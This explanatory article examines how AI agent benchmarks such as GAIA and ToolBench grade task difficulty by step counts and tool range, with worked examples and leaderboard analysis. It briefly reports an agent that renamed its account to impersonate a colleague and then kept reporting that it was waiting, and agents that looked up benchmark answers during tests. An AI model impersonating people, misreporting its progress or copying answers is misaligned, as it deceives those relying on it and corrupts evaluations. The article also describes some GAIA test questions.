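# Grading the difficulty of AI agent tasks by number of steps and range of tools

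## Steps, tools and difficulty: what is counted and why

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads a request, calls a piece of software, reads the result, and continues until it ends the task. Its tools are the pieces of software it can call, such as a web search, a spreadsheet editor, a database query or a messaging service. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. Many benchmarks also divide their tasks into difficulty tiers, such as Level 1 to Level 3 or easy to hard.

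Benchmarks often grade a task's difficulty by how many steps its solution takes and how many kinds of tools it needs. GAIA, a widely used test of general assistants, sets its three levels this way. Both counts take little effort, and a benchmark's makers can record them before any agent has tried the task. But benchmarks define "a step" differently, and a task with many steps is not always hard.

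### One small task, counted several ways

A useful example comes from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an engineering post by the company that makes the Claude models. A manager asks which members of a team overspent their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has three tools. One lists a department's staff with their job levels, one returns a person's expenses for a quarter, and one returns the spending limit for a job level. The team in the post has twenty people. With three people at two job levels, the whole solution fits on six lines:

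1. `get_team_members("engineering")` returns Ana (junior), Ben (junior) and Caro (senior).
2. `get_expenses(Ana, Q3)` returns Ana's expenses.
3. `get_expenses(Ben, Q3)` returns Ben's.
4. `get_expenses(Caro, Q3)` returns Caro's.
5. `get_budget_by_level(junior)` returns the junior limit.
6. `get_budget_by_level(senior)` returns the senior limit.

The agent then adds up each person's expenses, compares the totals with the limits and answers.

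Each line is one tool call, which is a request the agent makes to one tool, with arguments. A trajectory is the ordered record of the steps, and trajectory length is the number of steps, here six. Tool breadth is the number of different tools the task needs, here three. Some benchmarks instead count tool categories, which are groups of tools with a similar function or source. This task spans two categories if the staff list is in a personnel system and the other two tools belong to a finance system.

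All of these numbers change with the unit.

| Unit | Count for the travel-budget task |
|---|---|
| Tool calls, one at a time | 6 |
| Model turns, with independent calls sent together | 3 |
| Thoughts, actions and results, each as its own step | 18 |
| Tool calls, when one script does all the work | 1 |
| Different tools | 3 |
| Tool categories | 2 |

A model turn is one response from the model. Calls 2 to 6 must come after call 1 because they need the names and job levels it returns; calls with this kind of dependence are sequential. Those five calls don't need each other's output, so the agent can send them in parallel, in one turn. The task then takes six calls but three turns: one for the staff list, one for the five lookups and one for the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, lists turns and tool calls as separate numbers to log.

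Studies of coding agents also disagree about which unit to count. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, divide a trajectory into triples of a thought, an action and the action's result, and count each triple once. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, use the same triples but count the three parts separately, because neighbouring events in a log do not always belong together. Their method gives a count about three times as high for the same log.

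For computer tasks, the obvious unit is a human action, such as a click or a line of typing. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out a human solution for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. They counted the steps in each solution twice, first treating every action as a step, then treating all the actions a person could perform from the same screenshot as one step. Clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column would be three steps by the first count but one by the second. By the first count, tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc averaged 13.2 steps and tasks in the Chrome browser averaged 5.8. By the second, the averages were 4.5 and 4.3. So spreadsheet tasks are either more than twice as long as browser tasks or about the same length, depending on how steps are counted.

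The number of steps also depends on the interface. In the original travel-budget example, with twenty people, an agent either makes more than twenty separate calls or writes one block of code that makes them all. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that, on office-work tasks, agents with a command shell made fewer calls than agents with a set of separate tools. One shell command can repeat an operation that would otherwise need a separate tool call each time.

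### Whose trajectory

Benchmark makers often write down a solution, called the reference trajectory, before they test any agent. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has one for each task. This benchmark uses MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An average task shows the agent 15.2 tools, of which the solution needs 4.1. The rest are distractors, which are plausible but wrong. The reference trajectory averages 9.8 calls. The size of an average task could therefore fairly be given as 15, 4 or 10, depending on whether one counts the tools shown, the tools needed or the calls made.

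The observed trajectory is what a particular agent does when it attempts the task, and it can look very different from the steps the task requires. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, and point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 agent actions changed anything in the outside world.

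Agents can use different numbers of calls on the same task, and which agent uses more varies by task. In a case from *Beyond Task Success* (2026), the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro used 29 calls, while the related model K3 used 70. K3 made 19 requests to zoom into an image without specifying a region; 11 failed and the other eight returned the whole image. On a task about a nutrition label, however, Pro used 76 calls and K3 used 42.

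Several researchers therefore divide observed length by reference length. On the web tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference in the runs it completed, because it explored each site widely. Other agents stayed close to the human length but got stuck in dead ends more easily. Abhyankar and colleagues report that the best desktop agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. That range is probably too high for successful runs, because it comes from dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score that also penalizes steps spent on failed tasks.

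The number of steps an agent takes depends on both the size of the task and the way the agent works, a problem that studies of coding agents have examined closely. The way the agent works depends partly on its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and memory.

### Difficulty before and after testing

Benchmark makers assign difficulty when they label a task "hard" because its reference trajectory has fifteen steps. They can do this before any agent attempts the task, whereas measured difficulty is based on the share of attempts that fail.

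*MobileGym* (2026), a benchmark of smartphone tasks, ran eight models on 256 tasks and sorted the tasks into four difficulty levels by how often the models succeeded and how much partial progress they made. It describes the levels as diagnostic rather than intrinsic. That caution is right, because eight different models could produce different levels. *DARE* (2026), a study of software-repair tasks, makes the same point about its own failure rates. Its levels describe how hard a task is for the agents that attempted it.

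Human-based measures of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps, often don't match difficulty measured from model results. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation, labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they require. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human-based difficulty scores with difficulty estimated from model results and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets, though reasoning steps and question length correlated somewhat better than the other scores. Both studies tested question answering, not agent tasks.

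The evidence for step counts is somewhat better for agents. *DigiData* (2025), a dataset for phone-control agents, uses the average number of steps human users needed as a proxy for complexity, and success tended to fall as that number rose. On the travel-planning tasks of *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), GPT-5.1 scored 74.25 over all single-turn tasks, 67.62 on the hundred with the most tool calls and 64.88 on the fifty with the most. The total drop is about nine points, which is not large. The paper describes the tool-call count as a "coarse but practical proxy".

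Designers still want tiers because one average over all tasks hides too much. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) argues that improving mostly on tasks that were already easy is a different kind of progress from improving on hard tasks, and that only results broken down by difficulty tier show which kind an agent has made. Tiers also show when a benchmark consists mostly of small, simple tasks.

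A benchmark also needs hard tasks because, according to *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a test that current models almost fully solve at release is of little use for measuring the next generation. But failure alone is poor evidence that a task is hard. Of the 639 scored tasks in that study, 125 had no honest pass from any agent, and a pass rate of zero does not distinguish a demanding task from a broken one. A step count at least gives a reason in advance to expect a task to be hard.

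Tiers are also useful in training. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise the difficulty of practice tasks when an agent's average reward passes a threshold and lower it when the reward drops too far.

### Why length should matter

The simplest argument for counting steps is that each additional step adds another chance to fail. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. The agent then finishes the task with probability p^n. With p = 0.95, it succeeds on 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. With p = 0.99, it still succeeds on 82% of twenty-step tasks.

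Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can get before success drops to a chosen rate s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, that is 14 steps when single-step accuracy p is 0.95 and 69 steps when it is 0.99. Raising single-step accuracy by these four percentage points would hardly show on a test of short tasks, but it makes the feasible task about five times longer.

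Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to tasks measured in minutes of human work. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. The steps need not be equal, as long as the total risk in a stretch of work doesn't depend on how it is divided.

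A task with few steps can be harder than one with many if one of its steps is very difficult. For example, if an agent has a success rate of 0.95 on three steps of a four-step task and 0.30 on the fourth, such as reading a figure off a blurred scan, it finishes the task 26% of the time. If it has a success rate of 0.99 on each step of a twelve-step task, it finishes 89% of the time. Grading by step count would still put the twelve-step task in the harder tier.

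The formula assumes that steps are equal, that they fail independently, and that the agent never recovers from an error. The last two assumptions matter as much as the first. An agent that understands a service completely in 95 runs out of 100, and not at all in the other five, still has a success rate of 0.95 on any single step, but it finishes twenty-step tasks 95% of the time rather than the 36% given by the formula. An agent that fails 5% of its steps but notices and repairs half of those failures has an effective success rate of 0.975 per step, and it finishes twenty-step tasks 60% of the time.

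On the other hand, Sinha and colleagues found that models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built simulated web services and wrote chains of up to twenty subtasks, in which a later subtask may need something an earlier one produced. They also ran each subtask alone, so they could multiply the separate success rates and compare the product with the actual success rate on the chain. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts that it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty. It passed 72.7% of them. Across 19 models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4% on the nine full-length services without large blocks of tasks that no model passed. For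 chains of two, the prediction was almost exact.

Success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on the long chains, far less than multiplying the subtask success rates would predict. Part of the gap is an artefact of grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because a model that copes with the early part of a service tends to cope with the later part. As in the four-step example, most of the risk was in a few places. On the long chains, 169 failed runs left the service in the correct state but then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those came from just two services. The number twenty also needs care, because successful runs on those chains used a median of 14 tool calls.

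### Why breadth should matter

No formula relates the range of tools to difficulty, but a wider range can make each stage of tool use harder, starting with choosing the right tool. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. On tests with large tool libraries, letting the model search for tools instead of loading every description at the start raised the accuracy of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%.

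Other measurements show the same pattern. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that wrong choices and malformed calls became more common as tool descriptions filled the context, and that the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when it saw short lists fitted to the request, and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools.

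*ToolDreamer* (2025) is the exception. In its tests, the performance of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 held steady as the list grew from ten tools, until each model reached a hard limit on how many it could take in (about 50 for Qwen3 and 128 for GPT-4.1). But the added tools were irrelevant ones chosen at random, which are probably much easier to reject than near-duplicates. All four results also concern the number of tools the agent can see, while breadth in this section means the number a task needs, which can be one out of a hundred.

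Using several tools adds work in itself, because each has its own formats. A support-ticket tool might require a date as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024" and a user ID as "USR-12345" or "12345", and its formal description may not specify which. When Anthropic added sample calls to such descriptions, accuracy on complex parameters rose from 72% to 90%.

The agent also has to carry information between tools. In the travel-budget task, it takes each person's name and job level from the staff list, enters the name in the expense tool and the level in the budget tool, and then has to match each expense total with the right limit. With twenty people, more than 2,000 expense lines accumulate in its context.

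### Why the two counts rise together

A task that needs five different tools needs at least five calls, unless a script bundles them, so needing more tools raises the minimum number of steps. Tasks that need a wider range of tools also tend to have more parts. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gives desktop agents MCP tools alongside the mouse and keyboard. Its tasks with more available tools took more steps, had lower success rates, and often required the agent to combine tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) has simple and composite tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Most models retrieved more tools and made more calls on the composite tasks, and more of their calls failed.

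Sometimes steps and tools increase together by design. Tang and colleagues control their practice tasks with a single difficulty setting. Raising it increases the number of tools, the expected calls and the expected conversation turns, and also makes the simulated user less expert and the grading stricter.

Still, the number of steps is only loosely linked to the range of tools. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, counted tool calls on twenty tasks. Two tasks that involved web search needed far more calls than the others, 71 in one case. Without those two, the number of different kinds of work in a task showed no clear relation to the number of calls. For example, one task with a single kind of work took 14 calls, and one with three kinds took 9. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and kinds of work are not quite the same as kinds of tools. But in the travel-budget task,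 going from three people to twenty, still at two job levels, raises the number of calls from 6 to 23 with the same three tools.

When a benchmark's tiers increase both the number of steps and the number of tools, a drop in success from one tier to the next cannot be attributed to either alone. Separating their effects requires tasks that vary one count while keeping the other fixed.

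## GAIA: three levels set by steps and tools

In November 2023, researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023), a set of 466 questions that an ordinary person can understand and answer with patience and a web browser. Many other new benchmarks at the time used ever harder academic questions to challenge language models. A typical GAIA question asks for one fact that the agent has to find on a website or work out from an attached spreadsheet, photo or recording.

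Every correct answer is a number, a few words or a short list, so a program can grade the agent's final answer by comparing the two as text. The steps the agent took don't affect the grade. Mialon and colleagues compare the questions to proof-of-work puzzles in computing, which take effort to solve but almost none to check.

### How a question gets its level

Each question has a level, which depends on how many steps and how many different tools its solution takes:

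- Level 1 questions generally need no tools, or at most one tool and no more than 5 steps.
- Level 2 questions generally need roughly 5 to 10 steps and a combination of different tools.
- Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and any number of tools.

There are 146 questions at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3.

The people who wrote GAIA's questions also supplied the step and tool counts. The researchers drafted some examples, and paid annotators then wrote more. Each writer also answered the question and recorded the steps, tools and minutes it took. The counts therefore describe the writer's own solution, in which a step is whatever the writer chose to put on one line.

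Mialon and colleagues call the question writers' counts a proxy and apply the level definitions "loosely", because "step" and "tool" have no single definition and most questions have several routes to the answer. They also allow a question with fewer than 10 steps into Level 3 instead of Level 2 if it requires complex web navigation. This exception is sensible, but it lets somebody's opinion of how hard a question is override the count.

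### One question from each level

The GAIA paper prints the full notes for one Level 1 question, which asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*. The writer recorded eight steps:

1. Search Google for "nih", the US National Institutes of Health.
2. Click the top link.
3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
4. Choose "Clinical Trials" from a menu.
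5. Click the matching result.
6. Check the trial's dates.
7. Open the table view.
8. Scroll to the enrollment figure and write it down.

The writer listed one tool, a web browser, and took eight minutes. The paper's worked example has eight steps, which breaks the Level 1 limit of five. An agent with a good search tool might need only two calls, one to find the trial's page and one to read it.

The other questions with public answers have the same kind of notes. A copy posted by jomondal, in *agent_fc / metadata.jsonl*, includes a Level 2 question about a shell in the British Museum. The question gives the shell's catalogue number and asks how old some beads made from the same species are, according to a 2021 research article. The annotator looked up the shell, found that its species name was out of date, looked up the current name, and used that to find the article. This took ten steps,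 two tools (a browser and a search engine) and 12 minutes. Three of the steps only involve reading what is already on the screen, so an agent could do the task in about seven calls. The hard part, noticing that the name has changed, takes one step.

A Level 3 question in the same file asks what percentage of certain US food standards from 1959 had been replaced by 2023. The annotator used a browser, a search engine, a PDF reader and a calculator, and took 20 minutes. The recorded number of steps is 14, but the notes run to 18 lines, and some of those lines are instructions to repeat four earlier steps for each remaining food. Written out in full, the solution has 34 steps, with four for each of the seven standards and six for the rest of the work. All three counts are above 10, so the discrepancy doesn't affect this question's level, but one this large could change the level of a question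 near the boundary between Level 1 and Level 2.

The first 57 questions in jomondal's file show how loosely the levels follow the counts.

| Level | Questions | Average steps (range) | Average tools (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 6.0 (1–15) | 1.6 (0–3) |
| 2 | 33 | 7.3 (3–14) | 2.5 (1–5) |
| 3 | 7 | 9.6 (4–14) | 3.3 (2–4) |

The averages rise with level, but the ranges overlap almost completely, and the median question has six steps at both Level 1 and Level 2. Only five of the 17 Level 1 questions fit the Level 1 rule as written. A 15-step gift-exchange puzzle is in Level 1, while a question asking for the oldest disc in a shop's spreadsheet is in Level 2, although answering it required three steps, one tool and one minute.

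Four of the seven Level 3 questions have fewer than ten steps, and complex web navigation doesn't explain why some of them are rated Level 3. One is about a spreadsheet of foods, some of which appear twice under different names, and the hard part is knowing that a hoagie is a sandwich. Another has only four steps, but one of them is to open the publication records of every person in a file.

The tool counts have a similar problem. The writer of the acne question searched Google but listed only a browser. Most other annotators listed a browser and a search engine separately, so an ordinary web lookup counts as one tool or two depending on the annotator.

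### What the 2023 results prove

Mialon and colleagues tested their levels on the systems available in 2023, all of which used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They also typed the questions into a search engine to see whether the first page of results gave the answer, and measured how well people answered them.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
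| AutoGPT, an early agent, with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Search engine, first page | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| People's average time, in minutes | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.7 |

People scored 92% overall, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Every system did worse as the level rose, which Mialon and colleagues take as evidence that the levels are valid.

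The lower scores at higher levels show that the labels put the questions in a sensible order for the systems tested, but not how much harder Level 3 is than Level 2. A system would score zero whether the questions were slightly too hard for it or far beyond it. The scores are also weak evidence that counting steps and tools measures difficulty, because the levels already include the makers' judgement about which questions involve complex browsing. If they moved questions up because those questions looked hard, the lower scores are partly built in. A stronger test would ignore the labels and plot success against the annotators' step counts and tool counts separately.

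Mialon and colleagues found that annotators took longer on questions with more steps, but that the link between time and the number of tools was less clear. The annotators' times therefore provide some independent support for using step count to measure how much work a question involves, and less for using tool count.

People took 2.6 times as long on Level 3 as on Level 1, but their accuracy fell by less than seven points, so the extra steps slowed them down without causing many more failures. The systems' accuracy fell much more steeply, perhaps because they were less reliable at each step, as in the p^n model, or because some steps were impossible for them. The GAIA failures of OWL, a system of several cooperating agents, help to check these explanations. *OWL* (2025) attributes 33% of them to tools that could not do the job, mostly tools for web pages, images, audio and video, 21% to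 bad planning and 19% to the limits of the model itself. At Level 3, however, the system more often picked the wrong tool or ran out of room in its context, as one would expect when tasks need more tools and more steps.

Before release, two new annotators answered each question to check that it had only one correct answer. At Level 1, 75% of the questions passed without changes, compared with only 47% at Level 3, and the rest were repaired or removed. Long questions are evidently harder to write well, so some of the remaining ambiguity may be concentrated at Level 3. The human score is also slightly inflated, because it covers only questions that passed, and passing required at least one of the two annotators to answer correctly.

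### When Level 3 looks easier than Level 2

Some later agents score well above zero on Level 3, which allows a better test of the ordering. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents shared software for running agents on many benchmarks so that results are comparable. The *GAIA Benchmark* page of the leaderboard (HAL) gives results by level for 23 runs on the validation set, the 165 questions with public answers. The percentages are only possible if 53 questions are at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3.

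In three of the 23 runs, the agent did better on one level than on the level below it. The table lists those three runs, the top-ranked run, and a second run of o4-mini Low (OpenAI's o4-mini model set to reason briefly).

| Run | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 High | 38 (71.70%) | 58 (67.44%) | 11 (42.31%) |
| o4-mini Low | 38 (71.70%) | 44 (51.16%) | 14 (53.85%) |
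| o4-mini Low, different scaffold | 31 (58.49%) | 41 (47.67%) | 7 (26.92%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 (52.83%) | 48 (55.81%) | 6 (23.08%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18 (33.96%) | 24 (27.91%) | 8 (30.77%) |
| Average of all 23 runs | 51.2% | 42.2% | 27.6% |

These reversals are probably noise. Level 3 has 26 questions, so each one is worth 3.8 points. If o4-mini Low had missed one more Level 3 question, its score would have been 50%, below its Level 2 score. The same is true of Claude Opus 4, and two more correct answers at Level 1 would have removed GPT-4.1's reversal. If the true success rates equaled the averages in the last row, chance alone would put Level 3 above Level 2 in about two runs out of 23, which is how often it happened.

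The overall pattern is better supported. Level 1 scores were higher than Level 3 scores in all 23 runs, by an average of 24 points. But all the runs used the same 26 Level 3 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that these questions are harder for many agents than the 53 Level 1 questions, but not that long tasks are generally harder than short ones.

The scaffold affects scores about as much as the level does. With the same o4-mini model, one scaffold got twice as many Level 3 questions right as another. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% overall with one scaffold and 30.3% with another, a bigger difference than the average gap between Level 1 and Level 3.

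### What the levels still separate near the ceiling

GAIA scores have risen a lot since 2023. On the official leaderboard, which uses 301 test questions with secret answers, an entry dated 3 June 2026 scored 93.36%. The system combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller models. It scored 97.85% on Level 1, 91.82% on Level 2 and 87.76% on Level 3.

Those figures are inconsistent by one correct answer. Removing the validation questions from the full set leaves 93 test questions at Level 1, 159 at Level 2 and 49 at Level 3. The three percentages correspond to 91, 146 and 43 correct answers, or 280 in all, which is 93.02%. The published total of 93.36% corresponds to 281. The Level 3 score is therefore 87.76% as published, or at most 89.8% if the missing answer belongs to that level.

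According to the published scores for each level, the system missed two questions at Level 1, 13 at Level 2 and six at Level 3. Level 1 still stands out as easier. If the eight errors at Levels 1 and 3 had been spread at random across the questions in those two levels, six or more would have been at Level 3 only about 2% of the time. Levels 2 and 3 are no longer clearly different, because the system would have missed four Level 3 questions at the Level 2 error rate, compared with the six it did miss.

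The scores are also very close to those of the human annotators, who got 91.8% on Level 2 and 87.3% on Level 3. Most of the difficulty that the levels once measured is gone for this system, as it is for people. The remaining errors could easily be a mixture of careless mistakes and faulty questions.

The levels are still good at separating weak agents from strong ones. In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the same scaffold with two different models on the 103 validation questions that need only text. With Gemini 3 Pro, it scored about the same on all three levels (82%, 81% and 83%). With the weaker OpenPangu-72B, its score fell from 79% on Level 1 to 75% on Level 2 and 42% on Level 3. The two models were one question apart on Level 1, but on Level 3 Gemini got ten of the twelve questions right and OpenPangu got five. With so few questions, the size of that gap is uncertain,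 but an average over all 103 would have hidden most of it.

Scores on the validation set need some care because many of its questions are defective. In July 2026, *GAIA-Verified* (anivenu, 2026) audited all 165 questions and found defects in 27 of them (16.4%). The audit corrected nine answers and removed 18 questions that could not be fixed. Most of the defects arose because a web page had changed or disappeared, or because a literal reading of the question led to a different answer. The rest were plain mistakes by annotators. An agent that got every sound question right and every defective one wrong would score 83.6%. The strongest validation results are near that figure. HAL's page on reliability, *Benchmark: GAIA*, lists accuracies of up to 79.2%, and ReThinker scored 81.6% overall on the set's text-only questions.

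If the test questions had become defective at the same rate, about 49 of them would be defective now. The June 2026 system missed only 20 or 21 questions, so either the test set has a much lower defect rate, or the system often matched stored answers that an auditor would reject. Outsiders can't tell which while the answers are secret. Changes to the web may also affect the levels unequally, since a question that draws on five pages is more likely to be affected than a question that draws on one.

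Scores also depend on the number of attempts an agent gets. The software company Leni once reported 77.6% for its business agent on the validation set. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) corrects that figure, which mixed single attempts with the best of several. Regrading the stored runs gave 75.2% for one attempt and 83.0% for the best of several. That gap of almost eight points is close to the average difference between Level 1 and Level 2 on HAL.

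### Remembered answers and public answers

A step count measures difficulty only if the agent has to take the steps. One Level 2 question asks who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place named in the Book of Esther. The annotator needed six steps and two tools to find the passage, identify the country and look through a list of its prime ministers. A model that can recall the country and the prime minister from training needs no tools.

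Mialon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing questions whose answers did not appear in plain text on the internet, which protects the final answer but not the facts needed to reach it. They found that GPT-4 without web access could answer some of the browsing questions, mostly because it had memorized pieces of information and could combine them. Newer models know more, and Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested some of them in *SCOPE*, giving each two attempts at every validation question. Outside any agent system, GPT-4.1 solved 8.5% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 26.7%. An agent system that used both models, with search and browsing tools, reached only 32.7%. Memory doesn't explain all of Gemini's score, because some Level 1 questions are puzzles that need no outside information. Still, as models learn more, they can need fewer steps to answer a question, while its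 level stays the same.

A more direct problem with the validation set is that anyone can get the answers. NEAR AI's *GAIA validation split (nearai-bench packaging)* warns that the public data includes full written solutions as well as the answers, and that nobody should train on it. The official leaderboard no longer accepts validation scores because they were "no longer informative". Researchers still use the validation questions because these are the only GAIA questions they can mark themselves.

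An agent with a search tool can also find the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents do this on other benchmarks by looking them up on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. To prevent this on GAIA, *MCP-Flow* (2025) removes the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from every search the agent makes, but the agent can still search for the text of the question.

Leaked answers would hide the differences between levels, because copying a Level 3 answer takes no more steps than copying a Level 1 answer. Similar scores across levels on the validation set, like Gemini 3 Pro's, could therefore come from an agent that handles long tasks well or from one that has seen the answers. The June 2026 result is better evidence of ability because the correct answers were never public.

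### How later papers quote the levels

Papers that use GAIA often describe its levels in a sentence or a small table, and the descriptions don't agree.

| Source | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mialon and colleagues | No tools, or one tool and up to 5 steps | About 5 to 10 steps, several tools | Any number of steps and tools |
| Pei and colleagues | 1 to 2 steps | 3 to 5 steps | Extensive reasoning and tool use |
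| Tang, Cui and colleagues | Under 5 steps, few tools | 5 to 10 steps, search and calculator | Over 10 steps, many tools |
| *Benchmark: GAIA* | One tool or a short chain of reasoning | Several tools and several steps | Long plans with many actions |

The version with 1 to 2 and 3 to 5 steps is wrong. Only two of the 17 Level 1 questions counted earlier have one or two steps, and two-thirds of the Level 2 questions have more than five. The version with under 5, 5 to 10 and over 10 steps is closer, but it turns a loose guide into fixed limits and gives Level 3 a minimum length that it never had. Pei, Zhen and several of their co-authors also worked on *ReThinker*, so overlapping groups of researchers have described the same levels in two different ways.

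The official leaderboard now leaves out the numbers. It describes Level 1 as questions that very good language models should be able to solve, and Level 3 as a sign of "a strong jump in model capabilities". These descriptions define the levels by what models can solve rather than by the number of steps.

None of these descriptions predicts how long an agent's own run will be. *MCP-Flow* limits its agents to 10 steps on GAIA and reports that they rarely come close. Pei and colleagues report an average of 16.4 steps for successful runs, with over 30 turns on complex tasks. Both use GAIA questions, but their agents and ways of counting differ.

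Misquoting the limits doesn't change scores on GAIA, because each question is already labeled with its level, but it matters when someone uses the limits to sort new tasks. A task with seven steps and two tools would be in Level 2 under the original rules, but would have to go into Level 3 in Pei and colleagues' version because it has too many steps for their Level 2.

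## ToolBench and τc-Bench: two measures of how widely tools are spread

GAIA's higher levels require both more steps and more tools. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench, a large set of tasks for training and testing models on real online services. Its three levels come closer to varying only the tools. They depend on how widely a task's tools are spread, while the number of calls stays in about the same range.

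### Levels taken from a marketplace

The services come from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish functions for other programs to call. A RapidAPI "tool" is a bundle of these functions. For example, a weather tool might have one function for today's forecast and another for past rainfall. Qin and colleagues dropped the broken and slow ones, leaving 3,451 tools with 16,464 functions.

RapidAPI sorts its tools into 49 broad categories, such as sports, finance and weather. It also has more than 500 narrower collections, such as Chinese APIs and database APIs, whose members can come from different categories. ToolBench's levels follow this sorting:

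- I1 tasks use one tool.
- I2 tasks use several tools from one category.
- I3 tasks use several tools from one collection, which may cross categories.

Qin and colleagues chose the tools before creating the tasks. For I1 they went through the tools one by one. For I2 and I3 they drew two to five tools at random from a category or collection and took up to three functions from each. Tools drawn from the whole marketplace would mostly have been impossible to combine in a natural request. They then gave ChatGPT the functions' documentation and three human-written examples, and asked it for ten requests that needed those functions.

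The prompt describes a tool called "climate news", with functions for today's weather, past weather and news about climate change. An I1 request might ask for today's weather in Ohio, how often it rains there in September, and the latest climate news. An I2 version could replace the news with an air-quality reading from another weather tool. An I3 version could replace the news with a hotel search, if the weather and hotel tools were in the same collection of travel services. Each request takes three calls. The I2 and I3 versions are invented, but they follow ToolBench's rules.

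ChatGPT had to write requests that needed two to five functions at every level, including I1. What counts as "one tool" therefore depends on how RapidAPI bundles functions. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts every function as a tool, so under its definition an I1 request needs several.

### Success does not fall from I1 to I3

The original results don't support treating the levels as a scale of difficulty, though researchers often do. Fang and colleagues describe I1 tasks as simple and I3 tasks as complex, and Qin and colleagues call I2 and I3 "harder".

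Qin and colleagues ran each model both on one path and with backtracking. On one path, the agent repeatedly thinks, makes a call and reads the result until it finishes. With backtracking, it can abandon a path that isn't working and try another from an earlier point. The test had 600 requests at I1, 400 at I2 and 100 at I3. The table shows the percentage of requests that three of the models passed, including ToolLLaMA, which Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench.

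| 2023 results | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, one path | 43.3 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4, one path | 52.3 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, one path | 29.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT, backtracking | 60.0 | 73.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4, backtracking | 66.2 | 78.5 | 71.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, backtracking | 60.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

No model's score fell steadily from I1 to I3, even among the models left out of the table. With backtracking, every model that passed any tasks did slightly better on I3 than on I1. The three models in the table did best on I2, by margins too large to be due to chance. The main sign of the expected pattern is ChatGPT's score on one path, which halves at I3.

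### Passing by giving up

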